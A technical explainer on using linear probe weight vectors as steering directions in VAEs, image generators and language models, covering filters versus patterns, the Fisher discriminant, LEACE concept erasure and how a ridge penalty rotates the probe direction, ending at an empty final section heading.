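# Using a linear probe's weight vector as a steering direction, and how regularisation changes it

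## Probes, steering and ridge regression in brief

A linear probe is a formula that estimates a property from the numbers inside a trained neural network. The property might be the polarity of a molecule, the age of a face in a picture or the truth of a sentence. Researchers fit the formula after the network has finished training and leave the network frozen, so a probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the information was already there in a simple form. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the same internal numbers while the model runs, to make the output show more of the property. Many researchers use the list of weights in the probe's formula as the steering vector.

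A probe can predict well even when moving the model's activations along its direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a good score can mislead people who use probes to find what the behaviour depends on. For people who want to adjust the model, the practical risk is that the vector with the best predictive score may shift the output only weakly, or may also change a good deal else.

### Representations in three kinds of model

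A representation is the vector of internal numbers that someone reads or edits. What it looks like depends on the model.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a data item into a vector called a latent code, and the decoder turns a latent code back into a data item. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the encoder actually outputs a probability distribution over latent codes, not a single point. Training pushes the decoder to reconstruct the original item and keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed reference distribution, the prior. By convention, the prior is a standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean zero and variance one. Because the encoder's distributions stay close to the prior, a random draw from the Gaussian usually decodes into something plausible.

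Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, built a VAE of this kind for about 794,000 molecules, with latent codes of 256 numbers. They wrote each molecule as a string in SELFIES, a chemical notation in which any sequence of symbols corresponds to a valid molecule. They represented each molecule by the mean of its encoder distribution.

Image generators such as generative adversarial networks use only the decoding half of this arrangement. The generator receives a latent vector, usually a random draw from a Gaussian, and outputs a picture. Nearby vectors usually give similar pictures. Some designs first pass the vector through a small network, and researchers can then edit either the original or the transformed vector. Labelled examples are easy to make because the generator doesn't need an input photograph. A researcher generates pictures and has a person or a separate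 classifier label them.

In a language model, the representation is a hidden state. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass a vector along at each token position. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is usually called the residual stream, as in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026). The hidden state at a given layer is the sum after that layer's output has been added. It typically has several thousand coordinates.

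A researcher therefore has to pick a layer and a position in the text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text, at a layer a little under halfway through the model. Unlike VAE training, ordinary language-model training does not pull hidden states towards a Gaussian or any other known distribution, so it is harder to tell when a large edit has moved a hidden state out of the region where the later layers work normally.

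### Fitting a linear probe

Write *h* for the representation and *ŷ* for the estimate of the property. A linear probe is then

ŷ = w·h + b

where *w* is the weight vector, with one weight for each coordinate of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results.

To fit a probe, a researcher needs a set of representations together with the true value of the property for each. Elabid and colleagues calculated their values with RDKit, a standard chemistry program, and used them only after the VAE had finished training. Least squares then picks the *w* and *b* that make the total squared error as small as possible:

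Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)²

Here *i* runs over the examples, *hᵢ* is the representation of example *i* and *yᵢ* is its true value. The same method works for a yes-or-no property, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but many researchers then prefer logistic regression, which converts the score w·h + b into a probability through an S-shaped curve. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits its probes to language models this way. Both methods produce a weight vector that can be used for steering.

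A small neural network would often predict better than a linear probe, but it is less suited to steering because the direction that increases its prediction fastest varies from one representation to the next. For a linear probe, that direction is always *w*.

Comparing probes and directions requires a few statistical measures. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and is positive when the two tend to rise together. A covariance matrix lists it for every pair of coordinates in the representation. R-squared is the share of a numerical property's variance that the probe explains, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random example with a yes-or-no property scores higher than a random example without it, so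 0.5 is chance. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

R-squared and AUROC mean little unless they are computed on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones.

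### The ridge penalty

Least squares gets into difficulty under conditions that are common in probing. If the representation has more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many weight vectors reach the same smallest error. If the coordinates are strongly correlated, there may be a single best answer, but small changes in the data can swing it a long way, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard named in 1970, deals with both by adding a cost for large weights. It minimises

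Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error from before. In the second, ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector, which is the sum of its squared weights. The number *λ* (lambda), which is zero or larger, sets how heavily the formula penalises this length relative to the error. At *λ* = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary least squares. As *λ* grows, the weights shrink towards zero. For any positive *λ* there is exactly one solution, even when there are more coordinates than examples.

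Researchers usually choose *λ* by cross-validation. They divide the examples into several parts, typically five or ten, fit the probe on all but one part and measure its prediction error on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the errors. They do the same for other values of *λ* and keep the value with the lowest average error.

The penalty also depends on units. A coordinate that varies over a tiny range needs a large weight to have any influence, and ridge regression penalises large weights heavily. Gao and colleagues therefore standardise the representations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After the fit, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation to get a probe for the original representation, then scale the resulting vector to length one before they steer with it. Standardising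 before the fit influences the direction of the final vector.

### Steering and traversal

Steering replaces the representation *h* with

h + αv

where *v* is the steering direction and *α* is the strength, a number that sets how far to push. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the edited vector. A negative *α* pushes the other way.

Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment is a simple example of steering. They give a language model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and add a multiple of a sentiment direction to the hidden state from the last prompt token onward. They scale this addition to a fraction of the hidden state's norm. To test whether the continuation has become more positive, they compare the model's scores for eight words such as "great" and "excellent" with its scores for eight words such as "terrible" and "awful", before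 and after the edit. They also measure how much the same edit changes the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Without a limit on this side effect, a direction could look effective just because it disturbs the model more.

A traversal means steering in steps along one line, then decoding and measuring the output at each step. For example, Elabid and colleagues start from the latent code of an existing molecule and move along the direction for topological polar surface area, an estimate of how much of a molecule's surface belongs to polar atoms such as oxygen and nitrogen. They take 100 evenly spaced points on the line, spanning both sides of the start, decode each one into a molecule, and calculate its polar surface area with RDKit. They repeat this for 50 starting molecules and check whether the typical value rises along the line.

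The final measurement should come from the decoded molecule. Adding ε*w* to the representation, for a small number *ε*, raises the probe's own prediction by exactly ε‖w‖² whatever the decoder does with the result, so a rising probe score is no evidence that steering has worked.

### Steering with the probe's weights

To steer with a probe, a researcher collects representations, fits a linear probe for a property, scales its weight vector to a convenient length and adds multiples of that vector to new representations. Gao and colleagues call this "probe-then-steer". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists a classifier's weight vector among widely used steering directions, alongside the difference of means, which is the average representation with the property minus the average without it.

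*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses ridge regression to train a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the hidden state as a much longer list of values, most of them zero. It then multiplies the probe's weights by a matrix to get a vector that can be added to the hidden state.

Using a probe's weight vector for steering is convenient because the probe takes little compute to fit, the model needs no retraining, and the same vector can both predict the property and steer the model. But the probe is fitted only to predict the property from unedited representations. A coordinate can get a large weight because it helps cancel unrelated variation, even if changing that coordinate does nothing to the property. The weight vector is a filter that extracts the property from the representation, and it may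 differ from the pattern, which is the direction in which the representation shifts when the property changes.

A probe can also rely on a confound, a different variable that correlates with the property. Larger molecules tend to have longer SELFIES strings, for example, so a probe for molecular size could do well by tracking string length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a logistic probe can pick up any correlate of its label. Bandeira and colleagues note that a regression coefficient has a causal meaning, as the average effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed, only if the errors are unrelated to the predictors and no important confounder is missing. Someone who steers with a probe's weights relies on a similar causal reading, usually without having checked it.

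According to *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026), researchers typically choose the penalty *λ* by comparing estimates of prediction error on a validation set. Gao and colleagues likewise keep the value that gives the highest validation accuracy. Neither procedure measures how adding the weight vector to a representation changes the output. The choice of *λ* still affects steering, because the penalty generally rotates the vector as well as shortening it. The shortening doesn't matter, since researchers set the steering strength separately, but the rotation changes the direction in which the model is pushed.

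Elabid and colleagues used ridge regression for prediction but took their steering directions from ordinary least squares, so that the penalty would not affect the angle. This may not give a better steering direction, because the unpenalised vector is still fitted for prediction, and it can be very unstable when examples are scarce or coordinates are strongly correlated.

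## Theory: which direction the probe's weight vector gives

The weight vector *w* is the best direction for raising the probe's prediction. How well it changes the model's output depends on how the rest of the model uses the representation.

### The gradient and the smallest edit

Adding a vector *u* to the representation changes the probe's prediction by w·u, whatever the starting point. This dot product equals ‖w‖‖u‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so among all edits of the same length, the one in the direction of *w* raises the prediction most. EleutherAI points out in a blog post on steering that choosing a direction would be trivial if researchers knew the weights the model itself applies to its representations.

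The same reasoning gives the smallest edit that reaches a chosen prediction *t*. The edit has to satisfy w·u = t − ŷ. Any part of *u* that is perpendicular to *w* adds length without changing the prediction, so the shortest edit has no such part:

u = (t − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

Suppose *w* is (3, 4), the current prediction is 2 and the target is 7. The shortest edit that reaches the target is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An edit to the first coordinate alone would have to be about 1.67 long.

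These results are about the probe. Let g(h) stand for the property as someone measures it on the finished output, after the decoder or the later layers have processed *h*. If *g* is smooth, a small edit changes it by roughly

∇g(h)·u

where the gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the measured property rises with each coordinate. Steering with α*w* therefore changes the output by about α∇g(h)·w. If *w* is perpendicular to the gradient, the output does not change to first order, and if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, the property falls. Least squares never uses ∇g.

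Which step is shortest also depends on the units of the coordinates. If a researcher multiplies the first coordinate of every representation by ten, the first weight must shrink to a tenth to give the same predictions. A step along the new weights, converted back to the old units, then moves the first coordinate only a hundredth as far as before, relative to the others. The two probes therefore make identical predictions but give different steering directions. An actual shift in the representation, such as the difference between two hidden states, doesn't have this problem because it scales with the coordinates.

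### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed a similar problem in brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on many measurement channels and then take large weights as a sign that a channel carries the signal. A two-channel example shows why this can fail. Channel 1 records a signal *s* plus a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records the disturbance alone:

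h₁ = s + d
h₂ = d

Channel 1 contains the signal plus a disturbance, and channel 2 contains only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights, called the filter, are (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1 solely to cancel the disturbance. When the signal rises by one unit, channel 1 rises by one and channel 2 stays the same. This change, called the pattern, is (1, 0).

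We can now treat the two channels as a representation and steer it. Since s = h₁ − h₂ and d = h₂, adding the filter (1, −1) raises the signal by 2 but has the side effect of lowering the disturbance by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the disturbance unchanged. The filter moves the signal further even per unit of length, by 1.41 compared with 1 for the pattern.

The general relation between filter and pattern comes from the least-squares formula. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the representation and *p* the list of covariances between each coordinate and the property. With plenty of data, least squares minimises the average of (y − w·h)², after subtracting the means of *y* and *h*. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives Cw = p, and so

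w = C⁻¹p, where p = cov(h, y)

The vector *p* is the pattern, up to a scale factor. Multiplying it by C⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives the filter, and multiplying the filter by *C* recovers the pattern. In the two-channel example, suppose the signal has variance 1, the disturbance has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated. Then *C* has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0).

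Haufe and colleagues also prove a version that covers any linear probe, however it was fitted. The representation splits in exactly one way into a part proportional to the probe's score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The vector that multiplies the score is Cw/(w·Cw). This vector points the same way as *p* for ordinary least squares, but it may not for penalised or logistic probes, because it describes the shift that accompanies the probe's score, and a poor probe's score contains noise as well as the property.

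The filter and the pattern point the same way when multiplying *w* by *C* changes only its length. The simplest case is a representation whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Latent vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian as input to an image generator meet this condition exactly. The latent codes of a VAE meet it only roughly. The encoder means, which the molecule study described earlier used for its probes, vary less than randomly sampled codes, by an amount that can differ between coordinates. Hidden states in a language model can be far from meeting this condition, and the filter and the pattern can then point in very different directions.

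Haufe and colleagues measured the gap between a classifier's weights and the true pattern in a simulation with 64 channels. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each, in which a yes-or-no signal made up 10 percent of the recording, a structured disturbance 60 percent and random noise 30 percent. The fitted weights had a correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on their absolute size and 0.76 with a penalty on their squared length. Converting the same weights into patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the covariance of each channel with the label worked equally well. The squared-length penalty seems to have brought the weights closer to the pattern, as the algebra of the ridge path predicts.

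### Two classes: the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means

For a yes-or-no property, the pattern is the difference of means, written δ from here on. If a share *q* of the examples has the property, then

cov(h, y) = q(1 − q) δ

as EleutherAI shows in a second post. The factor q(1 − q) is the variance of the label and affects only the length.

The corresponding filter is the Fisher discriminant. It is the direction whose scores separate the classes best relative to their spread, so it maximises

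(w·δ)² / (w·Sw)

where *S* is the covariance matrix within the classes, averaged over both. The numerator is the squared gap between the two mean scores and the denominator is the variance of the scores inside the classes. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Sw must be a multiple of δ, so the discriminant is S⁻¹δ.

Least squares with labels of 0 and 1 also gives the direction S⁻¹δ. The total covariance *C* combines the spread within the classes with the gap between them, and Sadeghi and Becker use this to show that multiplying S⁻¹δ by *C* gives a multiple of δ. The difference of means solves the simpler problem of finding the direction in which a vector of length one gives the largest gap between the mean scores, ignoring the spread around them.

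In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between the classes on average. Within each class the channels are negatively correlated, and *S* has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on channel 2, whose mean is the same in both classes. Including channel 2 improves prediction, raising the correlation with the label from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the discriminant. But the discriminant is about 63 degrees from the difference of means, so a step of length one along it moves the representation only 0.45 along the line that joins the class means.

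The angle is always below 90 degrees, because δ·S⁻¹δ is positive, but it can come close to 90. Its cosine is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest variance within the classes along any direction divided by the smallest. For κ = 10,000, this bound is only 0.02.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, no score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression converges to the same direction under this assumption as the amount of data grows. With fewer examples than coordinates, *S* has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. If a hyperplane can also separate the two classes in the training data, a logistic probe's direction approaches the one with the widest margin between them as its penalty shrinks to zero. That direction may match neither the discriminant nor the difference of means.

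### When the decoder computes the property

When researchers label pictures that a decoder generated from representations, the labelled property is a function of the representation, y = g(h). If the representations are also Gaussian, there is a strong argument for steering with *w*.

The argument rests on Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. It states that

cov(h, g(h)) = C × (average of ∇g(h))

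Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ turns the left side into the least-squares weight vector, so *w* equals the average gradient of the decoded property. On average over all representations, a small step along *w* therefore raises the property at least as much as any other fixed step of the same Euclidean length.

This holds because adding the same small vector *u* to every representation shifts the Gaussian density by *u*. The density at each point *h* then changes, with respect to *u*, at a rate equal to the density times C⁻¹(h − mean). The average of *g* therefore changes at the rate C⁻¹cov(h, g(h)), which is *w*. This version of the argument works even if *g* is not smooth, which matters for molecules and yes-or-no labels, where a small edit either leaves the output unchanged or makes it jump.

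This proof depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose h₁ is a standard Gaussian variable, h₂ = h₁² − 1, and the decoder outputs h₁². A probe with weights (0, 1) then predicts the output on unedited representations with an R-squared of 1, but steering along those weights has no effect because it changes only h₂, which the decoder doesn't use.

The result is also an average over starting points. If the decoder outputs h₁² and h₁ is Gaussian with mean zero, the positive gradients above zero cancel the negative ones below it. The probe therefore gives h₁ zero weight, although moving h₁ further from zero would raise the property from almost any starting point. The guarantee covers only small steps, because a long traversal can leave the region where the average gradient describes the decoder.

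In a VAE, researchers often label each latent code with the property of the molecule or picture that was encoded. If the decoder reconstructs the input accurately, its output has nearly the same property value, and Stein's lemma applies approximately. The approximation gets worse as reconstruction errors grow or the latent codes depart from a Gaussian distribution.

Even when *w* is exactly the average gradient, the pattern, Cw, can be the better choice if the aim is to keep the representation typical. If we measure an edit by how unusual it is under the data, so that a step counts as large in a direction where representations hardly vary, the smallest edit that raises w·h by a fixed amount is parallel to Cw. If we use Euclidean length instead, the smallest such edit is parallel to *w*. The two directions are the same for a standard Gaussian but can differ greatly when representations vary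 much more in some directions than in others.

### When the property of the input shaped the representation

For the truth of a sentence or the sentiment of a review, the order is reversed. The property belongs to the input text, and the hidden state follows from it. A simple model of this is

h = m + y·a + e

where *m* is a constant, *a* is the shift that one unit of the property causes and *e* collects everything else about the text. If *e* is uncorrelated with the property, then cov(h, y) is a multiple of *a*. To imitate an input with more of the property and everything else unchanged, one has to add a multiple of *a*, which means moving along the pattern. Adding *w* instead changes coordinates that the property never touched, like channel 2 in the example, and gives the later layers a combination that no such change in the input would have produced.

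Imitation works only if the model passes the property on through the edited layer and token position. If later layers take it from an earlier token, the edit may do little. Confounds affect the pattern as well as the probe. If the true sentences in a dataset happen to be longer than the false ones, the difference of means includes the shift that length causes, and steering with it also pushes towards longer sentences.

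Sadeghi and Becker assume that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, δ. They therefore predict that the effect of a unit vector is proportional to its cosine with δ. The discriminant in the example above would then have 45 percent of the effect of the difference of means at equal strength.

Either description can apply to the same language model, depending on the label. If the label describes text the model has received, the property shaped the hidden state. If it describes text the model goes on to write, the later layers compute the property from the hidden state, so there is a stronger reason to use *w* as the steering direction. Stein's lemma still doesn't apply directly, because hidden states are not Gaussian.

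Haufe and colleagues discuss a comparable reversal in optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch brain cells on and off. Experimenters there set the brain activity themselves and observe behaviour, so they need a model that predicts behaviour from activity. Steering is the same kind of experiment, so a researcher can also avoid the Gaussian requirement by adding random Gaussian noise to a representation many times, measuring the output each time and regressing the output on the noise. By the argument behind Stein's lemma, the resulting weights estimate the average gradient near that representation, however the unedited representations are distributed. However, each data point requires running the model and measuring its output.

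### Worst-case optimality of the difference of means

Researchers seldom know how the later layers use a representation. EleutherAI's first post looks for the direction that is safest under this uncertainty. It assumes that the model computes a linear score β·h plus a constant for some concept, with unknown weights β. This concept may differ from the one in the researcher's labels. Labels for truth, for example, may contain human misconceptions that are absent from the model's concept. The only assumed link is that the model's score predicts the researcher's labels with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and must fall as the score moves towards the correct label, as the usual logistic regression loss does.

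EleutherAI first proves that β·δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, examples with the property would have an average score no higher than the others. Replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because this moves each class's score in the right direction or leaves it unchanged. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption that the model's score beats every constant guess.

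Conversely, any β with a positive dot product with δ meets the condition after suitable rescaling and choice of constant. The safest steering direction is therefore δ, because a step along it raises the model's score for every permitted β. For any other direction, some permitted β has a large component that opposes it, so steering in that direction lowers the score.

The two-channel example illustrates this if the signal is a yes-or-no variable, so that δ is (1, 0). The table shows how a step of length one changes the model's score for three possible sets of weights.

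| Weights the model uses | Step along the filter (1, −1) | Step along the difference of means (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +1.41 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | +0.71 | +1 |
| (1, 3) | −1.41 | +1 |

The probe's weight vector (the filter) is the stronger choice for steering if the model cancels the disturbance as the probe does, and the weaker choice if the model uses channel 1 alone. If the model's weights on the two channels are (1, 3), steering with the filter pushes the model the wrong way.

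The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, with no minimum size, because a permitted β can be arbitrarily small. The worst case also includes values of β that a trained model may be very unlikely to have, so someone with good evidence about β could choose a better direction than the difference of means. The theorem also assumes a linear score, which later layers may not compute.

The condition on the loss matters too, because researchers often judge probes by AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the two groups have equal means. Suppose every example without the property scores 0, while 90% of the examples with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. EleutherAI's theorem would not cover a model that used such a score.

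### Erasure with both vectors

The filter and the pattern can also work together in a single edit. Concept erasure aims to change representations so that no linear probe can predict a property from them, while altering them as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the best linear way of doing this. For a single label, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − p × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·p)

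where μ is the average representation and w = C⁻¹p. The fraction uses the filter to estimate how much of the property is present. The edit then subtracts that amount along the pattern.

In the two-channel example, with both means at zero, the filter recovers *s*, and the LEACE edit turns (s + d, d) into (d, d), which removes the signal and leaves the disturbance intact. Removing the component along the filter would give (d + s/2, d + s/2), which leaves half of the signal in each channel, which a new probe can detect. Removing the component along the pattern would give (0, d), which erases the signal but also erases the disturbance from channel 1. With the variances used earlier, the average squared size of this last edit is 5, compared with 1 for LEACE.

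The proof explains why the edit uses one vector to compute a score and another to subtract. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. If an edit computes a score r·(h − μ) and subtracts that multiple of a vector *v*, the remaining covariance is p − v(r·p). This is zero only if *v* is parallel to *p*, so the edit has to subtract along the pattern, whatever the score. The choice of *r* then determines how large the edit is on average. For a fixed r·p, the variance of the score is smallest when *r* is parallel to C⁻¹p. *LEACE* proves that this solution is the smallest under every measure of length that comes from an inner product, so the choice of units that affected the steering direction makes no difference here.

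The proof requires only finite variances, not Gaussian data. It makes no assumption about the later layers, so it gives no guarantee about the output. *LEACE* tested the effect by erasing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at the input of every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method that does not correct for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which *LEACE* attributes to damage to other useful information. This agrees with the two-channel calculation, although here the edit removes several directions at once because part of speech has many categories.

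The filter is unnecessary if the label of every example is already available. EleutherAI's second post shows that the smallest erasing edit then adds (q − y)δ to each representation. With equally large classes, it subtracts half the difference of means from examples with the property and adds half to the rest. This is ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the label, and that dependence means it can backfire. In preliminary experiments, new networks trained on the edited data often extracted the property better than networks trained on the original data.

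### The causal inner product

At the last step of a language model, the relation between the two kinds of vector can be worked out exactly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the formula that turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. Each token *t* has its own fixed vector γ(t), and the probability of *t* is proportional to exp(h·γ(t)). It follows that

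log [P(queen)/P(king)] = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Park and colleagues assume that the differences for all such pairs, including "woman" and "man", point in one common direction *r*. This direction then acts as a probe for gender in the next word. It depends only on the token vectors, so it cannot pick up correlated concepts as a fitted probe can. For example, if French texts were more often about men, a fitted probe might use signs of French to predict gender.

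Adding *u* to the hidden state changes the log ratio above by exactly u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). A vector that changes only gender must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender direction *r*. It must also be perpendicular to the corresponding direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalisation. The vector *r* itself is generally not perpendicular to those directions. Similarly, in the two-channel example, the filter for the signal is (1, −1) and the filter for the disturbance is (0, 1). Only multiples of (1, 0), the pattern of the signal, are perpendicular to the disturbance filter.

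To find the steering vector without listing every other concept, Park and colleagues define a causal inner product. This is a way of measuring angles, given by a matrix *M*, under which the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. They prove that M*r* is then the steering vector, provided that there are enough independent concepts to span the whole space. To estimate *M*, they assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary. This does not determine *M* completely, and they choose the simplest matrix that fits:

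steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ r

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Haufe and colleagues' conversion multiplies the filter by the covariance of the representations. The two recipes use different data, and nothing forces them to give the same direction.

Park and colleagues tested their recipe on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs shared a direction. Given the prompt "Long live the", steering from male to female made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The same edit left the log ratio of "King" to "king", a measure of capitalisation, roughly unchanged.

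They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this near-perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including in places where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the finding is weak support for the theory. The steering results are better evidence because they measure the effect of the edit.

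An edit can keep the log ratios between other pairs of words constant and still change those words' probabilities. After "He is my", a good edit towards female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged, but an edit that preserves the other ratios can still make "friend" more likely. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, address this by changing the definition of a small edit. They look for the hidden state that reaches the target probe score with the least change in the next-token distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

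The solution adds the probe's weight vector to the average token vector under the model's predictions, and then finds the hidden state that produces this new average. For a small step, this amounts to

Cov(γ | h) u = ε w

where Cov(γ | h) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The correction resembles the one in the 2023 paper, but it changes with the context. When the model is almost certain of the next token, this covariance matrix is close to singular, so in practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix before solving for *u*.

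The proof that this edit best protects unrelated outputs assumes that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every hidden state, not just for those in the training data. It also assumes that the next-token distribution splits cleanly into the concept and everything else. In tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, the edit disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe vector directly, even where these assumptions did not hold exactly. Directly adding the difference between mean hidden states also protected unrelated outputs well for several concepts. All of these tests edited the final representation, but steering usually takes place in the middle layers, where no simple formula connects the hidden state to the output.

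## Theory: how a ridge penalty shrinks and rotates the direction

As the ridge penalty *λ* increases from zero, the probe's weight vector rotates from the direction of the least-squares solution C⁻¹p towards that of the pattern *p*. Raising *λ* to improve a probe's predictions therefore also changes the steering direction.

### One factor for each direction of variation

Bandeira and colleagues give the ridge solution in closed form. After subtracting the means, and with the squared error averaged over the examples instead of summed, it is

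w(λ) = (C + λI)⁻¹p

where *I* is the identity matrix. Averaging only divides the old *λ* by the number of examples, and *λ* is on this per-example scale from here on. At *λ* = 0 the formula gives the least-squares vector w(0), and since p = Cw(0), the ridge vector is also (C + λI)⁻¹Cw(0).

Every covariance matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the representation varies without correlation. Let *s* be the variance along one of them. Multiplying a vector by *C* multiplies its component along that eigenvector by *s*, and multiplying by (C + λI)⁻¹ then divides the component by s + λ. The ridge penalty therefore acts on each component separately:

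component of w(λ) = s/(s + λ) × component of w(0)

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves an equivalent formula using the singular value decomposition, a factorisation of the data that gives the eigenvectors and variances directly. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) points out that one such decomposition is enough to compute the solution for every *λ*, so comparing the whole ridge path takes little more computation than fitting one probe.

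Ridge regression can also be derived by training on noisy inputs, a 1995 result by Bishop that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recall in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. If a researcher adds independent noise of variance *λ* to every coordinate of every representation and then fits ordinary least squares, the noise adds λ‖w‖² to the expected squared error, which is the ridge penalty. Along an eigenvector with variance *s*, the noisy representation has variance s + λ, and the factor s/(s + λ) is the share of that variance that comes from the original data. Ridge therefore barely changes the weight where *s* is much larger than *λ*, and shrinks it almost to zero where *s* is much smaller.

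### Shrinkage and rotation

If all the variances are equal, every component shrinks by the same factor and the direction stays the same. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the simplest case, in which the ridge vector is the least-squares vector divided by 1 + λ. The direction also stays the same if w(0) lies along a single eigenvector, or has components only along eigenvectors with equal variance. In every other case, the lower-variance components shrink more, and the vector turns towards the directions in which the representation varies most. Adjusting the steering strength can make up for overall shrinkage but not for this rotation, because it scales every component equally.

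Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.25, and the property is exactly their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). At *λ* = 1 the factors are 4/5 and 0.25/1.25, which gives the vector (0.8, 0.2). The first weight is now four times the second, and the vector has turned by 31 degrees. The table shows the same example for several values of *λ*. The last column gives R-squared after multiplying the probe's predictions by the best constant, which removes the effect of shrinkage.

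| λ | Direction (first weight set to 1) | Angle from least squares | R-squared | R-squared after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.73) | 9° | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 1 | (1, 0.25) | 31° | 0.925 | 0.967 |
| 10 | (1, 0.085) | 40° | 0.464 | 0.951 |
| towards infinity | (1, 0.0625) | 41° | towards 0 | 0.948 |

At *λ* = 1, more than half of the small loss in R-squared comes from shrinkage. Once the scale is corrected, a turn of 41 degrees lowers R-squared by only about 5 percent, because the second coordinate contributes so little variance to the property. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it would be similarly insensitive to the turn. Two probes with almost the same predictive score can therefore steer a model in quite different directions.

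The angle between w(0) and w(λ) never decreases as λ grows, and most of the turn happens while λ is between the smallest and the largest variance. If κ′ is the largest factor s/(s + λ) divided by the smallest, the cosine of this angle is at least 2√κ′/(1 + κ′), the same bound as for the discriminant and the difference of means earlier. In the example at λ = 1, κ′ is 4, so no weight vector can turn by more than 37 degrees. If λ is at most a tenth of the smallest variance, the turn is under 3 degrees.

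*Fractional ridge regression* (2020) replaces *λ* with the length of the ridge vector as a fraction of the least-squares length. This makes settings easier to compare across datasets, but the fraction does not determine the rotation. In the example, the fraction is 0.58 at *λ* = 1 and the direction rotates, but with equal variances there would be no rotation at the same fraction. Someone who plans to steer should therefore compute the angle as well.

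### The two ends of the path

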